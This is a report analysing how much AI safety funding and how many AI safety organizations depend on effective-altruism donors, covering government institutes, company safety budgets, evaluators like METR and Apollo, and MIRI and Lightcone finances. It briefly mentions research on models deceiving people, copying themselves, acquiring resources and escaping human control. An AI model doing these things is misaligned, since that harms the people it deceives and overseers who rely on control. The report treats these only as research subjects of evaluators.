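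The US institute's early leaders came from mixed backgrounds. In 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety and made four other senior appointments, listed in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that developed a standard method for training models from human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which received grants from Open Philanthropy. The center's project to test other companies' models became METR, according to his official biography, reposted in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*. Another appointee, Rob Reich, is a Stanford political theorist best known for criticizing big philanthropy.

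Before his expected appointment was official, some NIST employees threatened to resign because they feared that his links to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. They also objected that the department had rushed the hiring. The article relied on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many employees opposed the appointment.

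Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that President Biden's executive order had given the institute specific technical tasks, and he thought Christiano was well qualified for them. The official defense, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, was that the institute needed the country's top talent and had chosen the best people in their fields. That doesn't quite answer the objection, since an excellent scientist can still give too much weight to the risks that most worry him. The objection is strongest when such a person decides what to study, and weaker when he tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because other scientists can repeat that test.

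Two years later, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job over a different connection. The Washington Post reported, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), that he started on a Monday in April and that the White House forced him out on Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was feuding. The Commerce Department thanked Burns and told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction. Neither report attributes the decision to EA, although by then the administration's allies were treating Anthropic and EA as much the same thing.

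Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI models. Some critics feared the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

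The US center's staffing and funding are now about as independent of EA as those of any organization in the field, and it would easily pass the removal test. That independence helps the rest of the field less if the center's results stay secret, because nonprofits such as METR still have to do the public testing. The British institute would also keep its budget if EA vanished, but it might have more trouble filling its most specialized posts, partly because EA donors fund some of the fellowships that place AI specialists in government.

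### What AI companies spend on their own safety teams

AI companies don't usually report safety spending separately, so McAleese estimated it from the number of people involved. He multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary and then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. In symbols, the cost is

*C* = *n* × *s* × *m*

where *n* is the number of safety staff, *s* the median salary and *m* the ratio of total cost to salary. He guessed that Anthropic had 10 to 40 people working on safety, while OpenAI and DeepMind each had 5 to 20. With rounding, he put the yearly cost of each person at about $600,000 at Anthropic and OpenAI and $400,000 at DeepMind. Including Conjecture, a small London company, the total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

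The multiplier of 2 came from the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood spent 3.3 times its own. Using those ratios would change the $32 million to $26 million or $53 million, respectively. But neither nonprofit trains frontier models, and a company's safety researchers may run experiments that cost far more than their salaries. McAleese thought his figure was probably too low for this reason.

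It is also out of date. Anthropic had 164 employees in his table and now has about 5,300. If the proportion working on safety were still between 6 and 24 percent, Anthropic would have roughly 320 to 1,290 safety staff and spend $190–780 million a year on them, at $600,000 each. But companies that grow this fast hire many salespeople and engineers, so the proportion has probably fallen. At 2 percent, Anthropic would have 106 safety staff and spend $64 million a year. The highest estimate for Anthropic is about 12 times the lowest, before allowing for higher pay or more computing.

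Defining safety work is just as difficult. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing training from human feedback, a method that made models less likely to produce harmful answers and turned them into products people would pay for. Company safety spending would be very large if it included everyone who does such training, but little would remain if it included only researchers whose work has no commercial use, since Anthropic itself gives commercial value as a reason for keeping safety research in-house.

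Company grants to outsiders are easier to count, and much smaller. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous behavior. Some of that money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, rather than from the companies. Two months later OpenAI announced a further $10 million in grants for academics, students and nonprofits. Its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project adds about $7.5 million. These one-time sums total less than $30 million, an amount Coefficient Giving gave away about every four weeks in 2025. Anthropic's promise to invest at least $200 million a year in its evaluation partnership with Accenture is much larger, but it began only in September 2026.

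### EA's share of all spending

The table adds government and company spending to the philanthropic total for 2025. The government figures are $89 million for the British institute, $11 million for the US center, $20 million for Safeguarded AI and the assumed $50 million for the five other government bodies. These budgets follow different financial years, so they match 2025 only roughly. For companies, the table uses McAleese's old estimate and two larger amounts chosen to show how a higher figure would change the comparison.

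| What the total includes | Total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $499M | 71% | 98% |
| Philanthropy, the UK and US institutes, and Safeguarded AI | $619M | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with five other government bodies | $669M | 53% | 73% |
| All of the above, with companies at $32M | $701M | 50% | 70% |
| All of the above, with companies at $500M | $1.17B | 30% | 42% |
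| All of the above, with companies at $1B | $1.67B | 21% | 29% |

The broad count in the last three rows treats AI companies as outside EA. A strict reading would count OpenAI as part of EA because of its 2017 grant, and Anthropic because several founders signed the Giving What We Can pledge. If those two companies accounted for half of the $500 million in company spending, the broad share would be 63 percent instead of 42 percent. As with the OpenAI Foundation, the lower figure is more sensible.

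AI safety has outgrown EA by the total in the bottom row, but not by the total in the top row. The top row is the relevant one for a nonprofit looking for grants, because the money Google DeepMind spends on its safety team's salaries isn't available to it. If Anthropic hired another 100 safety researchers at $600,000 each, EA's narrow share in the fourth row would fall from 50 to 47 percent, but METR and Redwood would depend on Coefficient Giving as much as before. They might depend on it more if the new researchers came from their staff and they needed larger grants to match the companies' pay.

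Governments could replace only part of EA's money. Coefficient Giving granted $351 million in 2025. Britain could have replaced a quarter of that by giving the grantees the AI Security Institute's entire budget, but the institute would then have had to close.

Government spending is not catching up with philanthropy either. If Britain spread its extra £120 million over four years starting in 2026, and the other public spending in the table stayed the same, governments would spend about $200 million in 2026, compared with a forecast $1.8 billion from philanthropists. Including government spending lowered EA's narrow share by 18 percentage points in 2025, but would lower it by only about 6 points in 2026, from 56 to 50 percent.

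## Who founded the nonprofits and evaluation organizations

EA donors, or people with a background in EA, helped start most of the best-known AI safety nonprofits. Some of these groups still get nearly all their donations from the funder that launched them. Others, including METR, have found different donors, and Apollo Research has become a company with investors and customers. Field-wide funding shares average over these differences, so judging how far a particular group depends on EA requires looking at that group's own ties to EA, both at its founding and today.

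### How to trace an organization

Outsiders can usually check where an organization's founders worked before, who made its first large grant, who provided its first office or legal home, and who sat on its first board. Many new nonprofits begin under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations and handles payroll for a project with no legal status of its own. The sponsor is easy to miss later because its name usually disappears from the project's website once the project leaves.

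Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models deceive people, had an EA-linked fiscal sponsor and an EA-linked first large donor. It announced its launch on the EA Forum in 2023, with a team of eight and Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. It was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, enough to close the gap. *Regranting in 2026* lists another $335,000 that three of Manifund's grantmakers directed to Apollo between August and December. One of them was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, whose models Apollo later tested. Open Philanthropy then gave a further $2,178,700, according to its *Apollo Research — General Support*.

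In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, which also included Macroscopic Ventures, an investor classed as EA-linked only under the broad count. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research. One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very fast AI progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who led Apollo at its launch, is still its chief executive.

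Official biographies are a poor guide to past ties, because they are short and stress whatever suits the current job. METR's biography page *Chris Painter* describes its president as a former fellow at the US Defense Department's AI center who had earlier worked on machine learning in medicine and biotechnology. It omits his part-time contract work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2019, so a researcher who relied on it would take him for a newcomer from the defense world.

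A single year's accounts can also be misleading. Open Philanthropy made four grants totaling $9.42 million to Redwood Research when it was new, and later gave it $10.7 million over 18 months. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that Redwood's revenue then fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Some of the article's other totals are wrong, but such a drop is plausible for a group that relies on a few large grants, especially if it records each grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and drew down its savings. Its revenue that year, taken alone, would suggest that it had stopped depending on EA donors, but Coefficient Giving made its $36 million grant the following year.

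### Twelve organizations

The table covers eleven prominent organizations that test AI models, do technical safety research or write AI policy. It leaves out government institutes, academic laboratories, training programs and the rationalist community's own institutions. RAND, a large American research institute, is included for comparison because it is much older than EA. This selection probably overstates how often EA helped found an AI safety organization, because prominent groups needed money to grow and EA donors had most of it. "Not established" means there is too little evidence to decide.

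| Organization | Started | Founding ties | Money today | EA-linked by the narrow count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022 | Project of the Alignment Research Center, an Open Philanthropy grantee | Foundations, individuals, pooled funds, UK government | Probably not |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Rethink Priorities as sponsor, Open Philanthropy startup grant | Investors, fees, some philanthropy | Not established |
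| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9.4M from Open Philanthropy while new | Large Coefficient Giving grants | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Early money from Open Philanthropy and FTX | Not established | Not established |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Founder trained at a Berkeley center that Open Philanthropy helped launch | Coefficient Giving and at least four others | Probably |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Open Philanthropy grant of $2.0M | Coefficient Giving, for 96% of listed donations | Yes |
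| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Not established | Not established |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | $55M from Open Philanthropy | Not established | Not established |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | Rethink Priorities, with Open Philanthropy money | Not established | Not established |
| Transluce | 2024 | AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann; first donors not established | Not established | Not established |
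| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | 2025 | Miles Brundage, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI | Coefficient Giving among several donors | Not established |
| RAND | 1948 | US military research project | Mostly US government | No |

Every organization in the table except possibly Transluce is EA-linked by the broad count, including RAND, but only Redwood and Epoch clearly are by the narrow count. The counts differ so much because a single grant or a founder's old job is easy to find, while few groups publish the full list of donors and amounts needed for the narrow count.

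*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. If that is right, the center fell just short of being EA-linked by the narrow count, and one more modest grant from Open Philanthropy would have made it qualify.

Epoch AI has by far the best records. *Our funding* lists every donation of at least $70,000. The gifts with stated amounts total $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving. The other listed donors, including Jaan Tallinn and his fund, gave a combined $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving's latest gift, $22.7 million in October 2026, is probably the first installment of the $68 million it committed over three years, since it is almost exactly a third of that amount.

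The 96 percent share applies only to donations. Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government and investment firms, and it doesn't publish the fees. Those fees would have to exceed $45 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income below half, which is very unlikely because Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

### METR and the money it refuses

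METR began as ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's model-testing project, led by Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI. The center received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Around the end of 2023, ARC Evals announced that its "incubation period" was over and it was becoming a separate nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser, and METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

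In 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors convened by TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, roughly 11 times what Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center in 2022. The donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of whom came out of EA.

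METR now also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, traders from the firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, but several donors with closer ties to EA are, including Longview Philanthropy, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Effektiv Spenden, a German group that directs donations to charities it considers effective. METR doesn't publish the amounts on that page, so nobody can use it to calculate exactly how much of the funding comes from EA. But METR could very probably survive if any one of these donors left.

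METR also takes no money from AI companies and no compensation for assessing their risks, but it does accept free access to their models. It has tightened its rule on donations from the companies' employees. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. With a $20 million budget, METR could have taken $9.9 million from people who owned shares in the companies it tested. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

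The words "at the direction of" would forbid a grant like the one Hubinger helped direct to Apollo, even if none of the money was his own. But they may not cover an Anthropic employee's donation to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, because the employee hasn't directed the money there.

The ban is expensive because METR is turning away donations from Anthropic's staff just as they are becoming rich enough to be major donors. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was limited partly by its fundraising, since it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay keeps rising. If other foundations don't make up the difference, METR's independence from AI companies may make it more dependent on donors linked to EA.

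Other evaluators set different limits on money from AI companies. Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price but refuses grants, investments and any payment that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). AVERI, which wants outside audits of advanced AI to become universal, accepts credits for using models but no cash from their developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It does take donations from those developers' employees, whom Brundage, its founder, calls "people who know where the bodies are buried" in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

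Even with these rules, evaluators still need companies to give them access. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that no law obliges a company to let METR test an unreleased model, so a company could respond to a harsh report by not inviting METR back. METR has worked with at least five large AI companies, which limits the damage any one of them could do, but all of them might prefer a gentler evaluator.

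METR has kept more of its old ties through its staff than through its finances. Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy as a grantmaker and AI strategist, is now on METR's technical staff. Megan Kinniment, another member, was a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Only a handful of METR's staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined, but at least fourteen had been active in AI safety if fellowships, grantmaking and student projects count. Neither number measures how many belong to EA, since people can enter AI safety without joining the movement. More recent recruits have come from a wider range of backgrounds. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions researchers from top doctoral programs, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit.

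### FAR.AI and its five supporters

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022. Gleave had done his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, whose center Open Philanthropy had helped launch. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* credits the 2025 commitments to a "diverse group of leading organizations" and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund as principal supporters. CSET is a think tank that also makes research grants. Helen Toner was its Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants when she testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*).

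The announcement doesn't give each supporter's share, but Coefficient Giving probably supplied more than half. For it to have supplied less, the others must have committed more than $15 million. Schmidt Sciences gave only about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant was about $380,000, and the AI Safety Fund started with $10 million for all its grantees. If Schmidt Sciences gave FAR.AI half of its AI safety money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave three times its average grant, and the AI Safety Fund gave a fifth of its starting money, they would have given about $8.1 million in total, leaving CSET to provide almost $7 million. A large multi-year commitment from Schmidt Sciences or an unnamed donor could make this estimate wrong.

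The five supporters share some donors, so much of the $30 million could come from Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, the Schmidts and a few AI companies.

FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a policy research team and support at least 20 fellows annually. This growth affects the removal test because a grant that makes an organization larger can also make it more dependent on the grantmaker. If Coefficient Giving had left when FAR.AI had 15 researchers, FAR.AI might have survived on its other supporters. With 30, it would probably have to lay people off. FAR.AI is right that having several funders helps it "weather funding environment changes", but this would help much more if a smaller funder left than if the largest did.

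### RAND, founded without EA

AVERI, one of the newest groups in the table, has some ties to EA, although it began after EA's reputation had collapsed and its founder is best known for his work at OpenAI. IFP's *Miles Brundage* lists an earlier job for him at the Future of Humanity Institute, and AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* names Coefficient Giving among AVERI's first donors. RAND is a clearer example of an evaluator without such ties. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, six decades before EA existed, and it mostly does research for the US government.

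RAND's ties to EA are recent. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET, which launched with Open Philanthropy's money. Helen Toner, who helped him found CSET, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy (Toner 2024). Giving Matheny this discretion is evidence of a personal connection, but it also gives Open Philanthropy less say over how RAND spends the money than a grant for a particular study would.

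Coefficient Giving also supports RAND's part of Canary. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a gift of $10 million over three years. METR's $17 million left about $21 million of the Audacious money for RAND. Coefficient Giving supplied about a third of RAND's funding for Canary if its gift was in addition to that $21 million, or nearly half if the gift was part of it.

RAND as a whole passes the removal test, since losing its EA donors would barely affect it. Its Canary team could fail the test, because it might have to shrink without them. METR grew out of EA's network and later moved to other donors, whereas RAND began with no connection to EA and later took money from EA donors. A list of founders would therefore put METR inside EA and RAND outside it, even though Coefficient Giving is listed among RAND's donors and not among METR's.

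### Policy groups in Washington

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, October 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared in the capital and that most had links to EA. The article drew on evidence about the groups' funding and their founders' backgrounds.

IAPS was funded by Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance. IAPS therefore depended largely on Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy had also given grants to the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist, and to the Center for a New American Security, an older defense think tank. An unnamed source said the defense think tank was coordinating with IAPS. Neither organization replied to Matsakis's request for comment, so the claim rests on that one source.

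For the other two groups, the evidence of ties to EA was their founders' past involvement in it. Eric Gastfriend, a founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard. Daniel Colson, who launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had once helped run a project to create EA groups at every college.

Gastfriend said he was paying for the whole project himself. If so, no EA donor could have shut it down, and his group was more financially independent than most of those in the table. Colson's institute said its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Outsiders couldn't check this or tell whether the donors were effective altruists or critics of the movement. Colson had tried to distance himself from EA after Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest. The broad count includes both groups because of their founders' pasts, but the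 article gives no evidence that would put either in the narrow count.

Matsakis thought IAPS and Colson's institute belonged to "the same broad ideological tradition", concerned above all with AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. This is a claim about the groups' ideas, and it could also be true of a group funded entirely by its founder. It gives lawmakers a good reason to hear from other people too, as she recommended, but it doesn't establish that EA donors were directing what these groups told Congress.

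### What a founder's past explains

A founder's past is a good guide to what an organization studies and whom it hires first. Most of Apollo's founders came from alignment research, and they set out to study deception, which alignment researchers worried about long before most companies tested for it. Donors seem to have less influence on what an organization studies. When METR was called ARC Evals, it investigated whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. After it switched to funding from mainstream foundations, it continued to study whether AI agents could escape human control. This continuity suggests that the staff chose the subject. But the Audacious donors may have picked METR because they liked its existing plans, and so had no reason to ask for a change.

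METR, Apollo and AVERI have similar pasts and overlapping networks, but they have made very different decisions about funding. METR refuses payment from the companies it tests and gifts from their employees, whereas Apollo asks for such payment and AVERI accepts such gifts. If EA had controlled these organizations, one would expect more uniform rules on a question this important.

A founder's past also doesn't determine the results. Many people in AI safety expect AI to speed up software development quickly, and they might have welcomed a study that found large gains for programmers. But METR's randomized trial found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. SaferAI, which grades companies on their safety practices, gets much of its money from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has lowered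 Anthropic's grade three times. It has also consistently ranked Anthropic first, which a suspicious reader could cite as a sign of bias.

Epoch is a harder test because it depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. It takes no position on whether AI progress is good or bad, doesn't lobby, has helped OpenAI build a mathematics benchmark, and invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. None of this looks like the work of a group under orders to slow AI down. But Epoch's managers could still avoid a project because they expect Coefficient Giving to dislike it, and nobody outside would know.

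Controlling an organization requires some way to force its decisions, such as withholding next year's grant, replacing the board or dismissing the director. A founder's past job at an EA organization gives EA no such power. If Hobbhahn changes his mind about which risks matter most, Apollo's research will probably change too, so his past helps predict what Apollo will do. But to stop him, EA donors would need a vote on Apollo's board or to provide a large enough share of its income.

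## Rationalist institutions and who funds them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a rationalist AI safety organization, started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, about nine years before EA took shape, so rationalism is a second origin of the field and not a branch of EA. Open Philanthropy later became a major funder of both MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and then stopped funding them. MIRI survived on cryptocurrency money, and Lightcone on private donations and grants from Jaan Tallinn. But in early 2026 MIRI accepted $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

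### From the Singularity Institute to Lighthaven

Until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, launched LessWrong in 2009. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which has run workshops on reasoning since 2012, later became the legal home of Oliver Habryka's team, which revived LessWrong and started the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Habryka then moved the work to a new charity, Lightcone, as he explained in Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that it rents out for conferences and research programs.

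According to The Standard, EA's focus on AI owes much to rationalism. One Lightcone donor recalled first hearing of both advanced AI and effective altruism on LessWrong. The two communities also shared events and software. MIRI staff attended a 2017 EA conference in Boston where Jason Matheny, now president of RAND, spoke, and Lightcone Infrastructure wrote much of the code behind the EA Forum. But both communities already existed when these ties formed. MIRI would have existed without EA, though probably with less money.

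### MIRI's income

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names everyone who has given at least $500,000 since 2000: the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Vitalik Buterin and two anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Gifts of that size were once rare. Nate Soares's 2015 summer appeal, MIRI's largest until then, raised $631,957 from 263 donors. Two years later, a single Ethereum investor gave $1.01 million, according to *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute reposted.

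Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. That is 27 percent of the estimated $55 million that MIRI raised from 2000 to 2025. The site is partly machine-generated, and its own checking system could not verify the estimate.

| When | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 263 donors | $0.6M |
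| 2016–2020 | Open Philanthropy | About $14.8M |
| 2017 | An Ethereum investor | $1.0M |
| 2021 | All sources, including about $15M in cryptocurrency | $25.6M |
| 2023 | All sources | $1.9M |
| 2024 | All sources | $1.5M |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors | $1.8M |
| December 2025 | Match from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6M |
| Early 2026 | An anonymous donor | $2.9M |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M |

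The $25.6 million figure for 2021 comes from Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*. The wiki attributes the $15 million cryptocurrency gift to Buterin, but MIRI's own list shows a gift from an anonymous Ethereum investor that year, so the wiki may have the wrong person. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether an anonymous investor is an effective altruist, so any estimate of EA's share of MIRI's income has to leave that money unclassified.

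The 2021 windfall allowed a practical test of MIRI's independence. Open Philanthropy's known grants to MIRI ended in 2020, yet MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in every year from 2019 to 2024. In 2024 it raised only $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million, according to tax filings reported in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It covered the gap from savings. MIRI had planned a fundraiser that year but dropped it because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024). During this time it also gave up its main research program and turned to warning the public about AI, a change no donor could have stopped because MIRI already had the money.

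By late 2025 MIRI's savings were running down. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). It raised $3.4 million, including Tallinn's match. It then received the two large gifts, which helped to roughly triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

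Moskovitz supplied 61 percent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from December 2025 on. If he counts as an EA funder, as Coefficient Giving does, MIRI is EA-linked even by the narrow count when judged by that money alone, though it would not have been a year earlier.

MIRI still passes the removal test, at least for a while. Its $10 million in savings and $16.3 million in new money would last a little over three years at $8 million a year. Without Moskovitz's gift it would have $16.3 million, or two years' spending, which is the reserve it aims for. After that it would need large donors again, because the 350 people who gave in December covered less than a quarter of a year's budget. MIRI has relied on windfalls before, but it can't count on another.

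### Why Good Ventures stopped funding rationalists

Lightcone had no comparable savings when it lost Open Philanthropy's funding. It had received $4.5 million in September 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and $2.96 million over two years in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* labels $370,000 of the 2023 money an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several minor causes, which ended any prospect of renewal. Good Ventures did not publish a list of those causes, but Moskovitz and Habryka argued at length about the rationalists in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*.

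Moskovitz objected to "decoupling", the rationalist practice of judging an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it. He thought it led rationalists to welcome people with fringe views as long as they had been right about one unpopular thing. He also felt responsible for whatever his money supported, and he couldn't vet every grantee. "I don't want to wake up anymore to somebody I personally loathe getting platformed," he wrote, and he didn't want to discover that he had paid for it. He wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," though he accepted that he might be giving up some good projects.

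Habryka described the policy as a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" and asked funders to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. He said rationalists were very selective about whom they respected. He also argued that the strange questions Good Ventures was abandoning, such as the suffering of wild animals, had helped attract Tallinn, Buterin and Jed McCaleb as donors. Moskovitz doubted this but conceded that he had cut in "broad strokes" because a more selective approach had failed.

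Moskovitz and Habryka both wanted more funders, and Moskovitz thought the rationalists would be stronger with donors who shared their norms. Habryka was harsher about his former funder. He wrote that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", and added that most readers would disagree.

Open Philanthropy's staff had not concluded that Lightcone was ineffective. Eli Rose, who worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for efforts to bring people and knowledge into AI safety. Good Ventures ended the funding because of a donor's discomfort, before Rose's team had decided whether to continue it. This fits the assurance in *An update from Good Ventures* that the cuts did not reflect the value of grantees' work.

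In October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would return to funding research on digital minds and would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future. He did not mention the rationalist community, and two months later Habryka believed that Lightcone was still on the blacklist. Soon afterward, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. MIRI thanked him by name but did not mention Good Ventures or explain why he gave. He may have changed his mind about rationalists, or he may distinguish MIRI's public campaign from the online community he disliked.

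### How Lightcone survived

Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asked for about $3 million and cited a "shifting funding landscape". When the appeal ended, Lightcone had raised a little over $2 million and was still postponing a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven's mortgage. It made the payment in 2025 with help from Tallinn's fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

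Lightcone Infrastructure published unusually detailed accounts for 2025. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run and earned $3.2 million, leaving a gap of $400,000. LessWrong and other projects needed another $1.7 million, and the late interest payment added $1 million. Donations of about $3.1 million covered the total. Tallinn's fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure*. If Lightcone received all of it, the grant made up about two-fifths of its donations.

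But Tallinn is giving Lightcone less than his fund recommends, because he and a related charity provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement of claims by the bankrupt FTX. He expects to pay only half of what the fund recommends until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million. Lightcone had applied for a 25 percent match on its next fundraising appeal and got 12.5 percent. The settlement was therefore still reducing Lightcone's income three years after FTX collapsed.

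In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month's money left. Habryka said it needed $2 million to continue as before and would probably close and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* later showed a total of $1,457,155. If that included matching funds, other donors had given about $1.3 million, which would have fallen short of the $1.4 million without the match.

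Lightcone has passed the removal test for Open Philanthropy's money, because it kept working after that funding ended. Its staff bore part of the loss, as their pay has been slipping below the level set by Habryka's policy, which is about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry. Lightcone also expects no more money from the EA Infrastructure Fund, because Habryka thinks the fund's new leaders will worry more about its reputation. Losing Tallinn's funding as well would probably force Lightcone to close, so it is independent of EA only if Tallinn does not count as an EA donor.

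EA money may also reach Lightcone through rent. The training program MATS paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the venue's revenue. If EA donors paid MATS's costs, some of their money reached Lightcone even though the largest of them refused to fund Lightcone directly. MATS is moving to its own building, and Habryka expects to replace it eventually with tenants who pay more per day.

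### Halting AI or regulating it

MIRI and the large EA funders agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about what to do. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its governance team has drafted an international agreement and studies how inspectors could monitor the chips used to train advanced models. Soares, now MIRI's president, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He would end the training of general-purpose systems and let work continue on specialized ones, such as those for cancer research.

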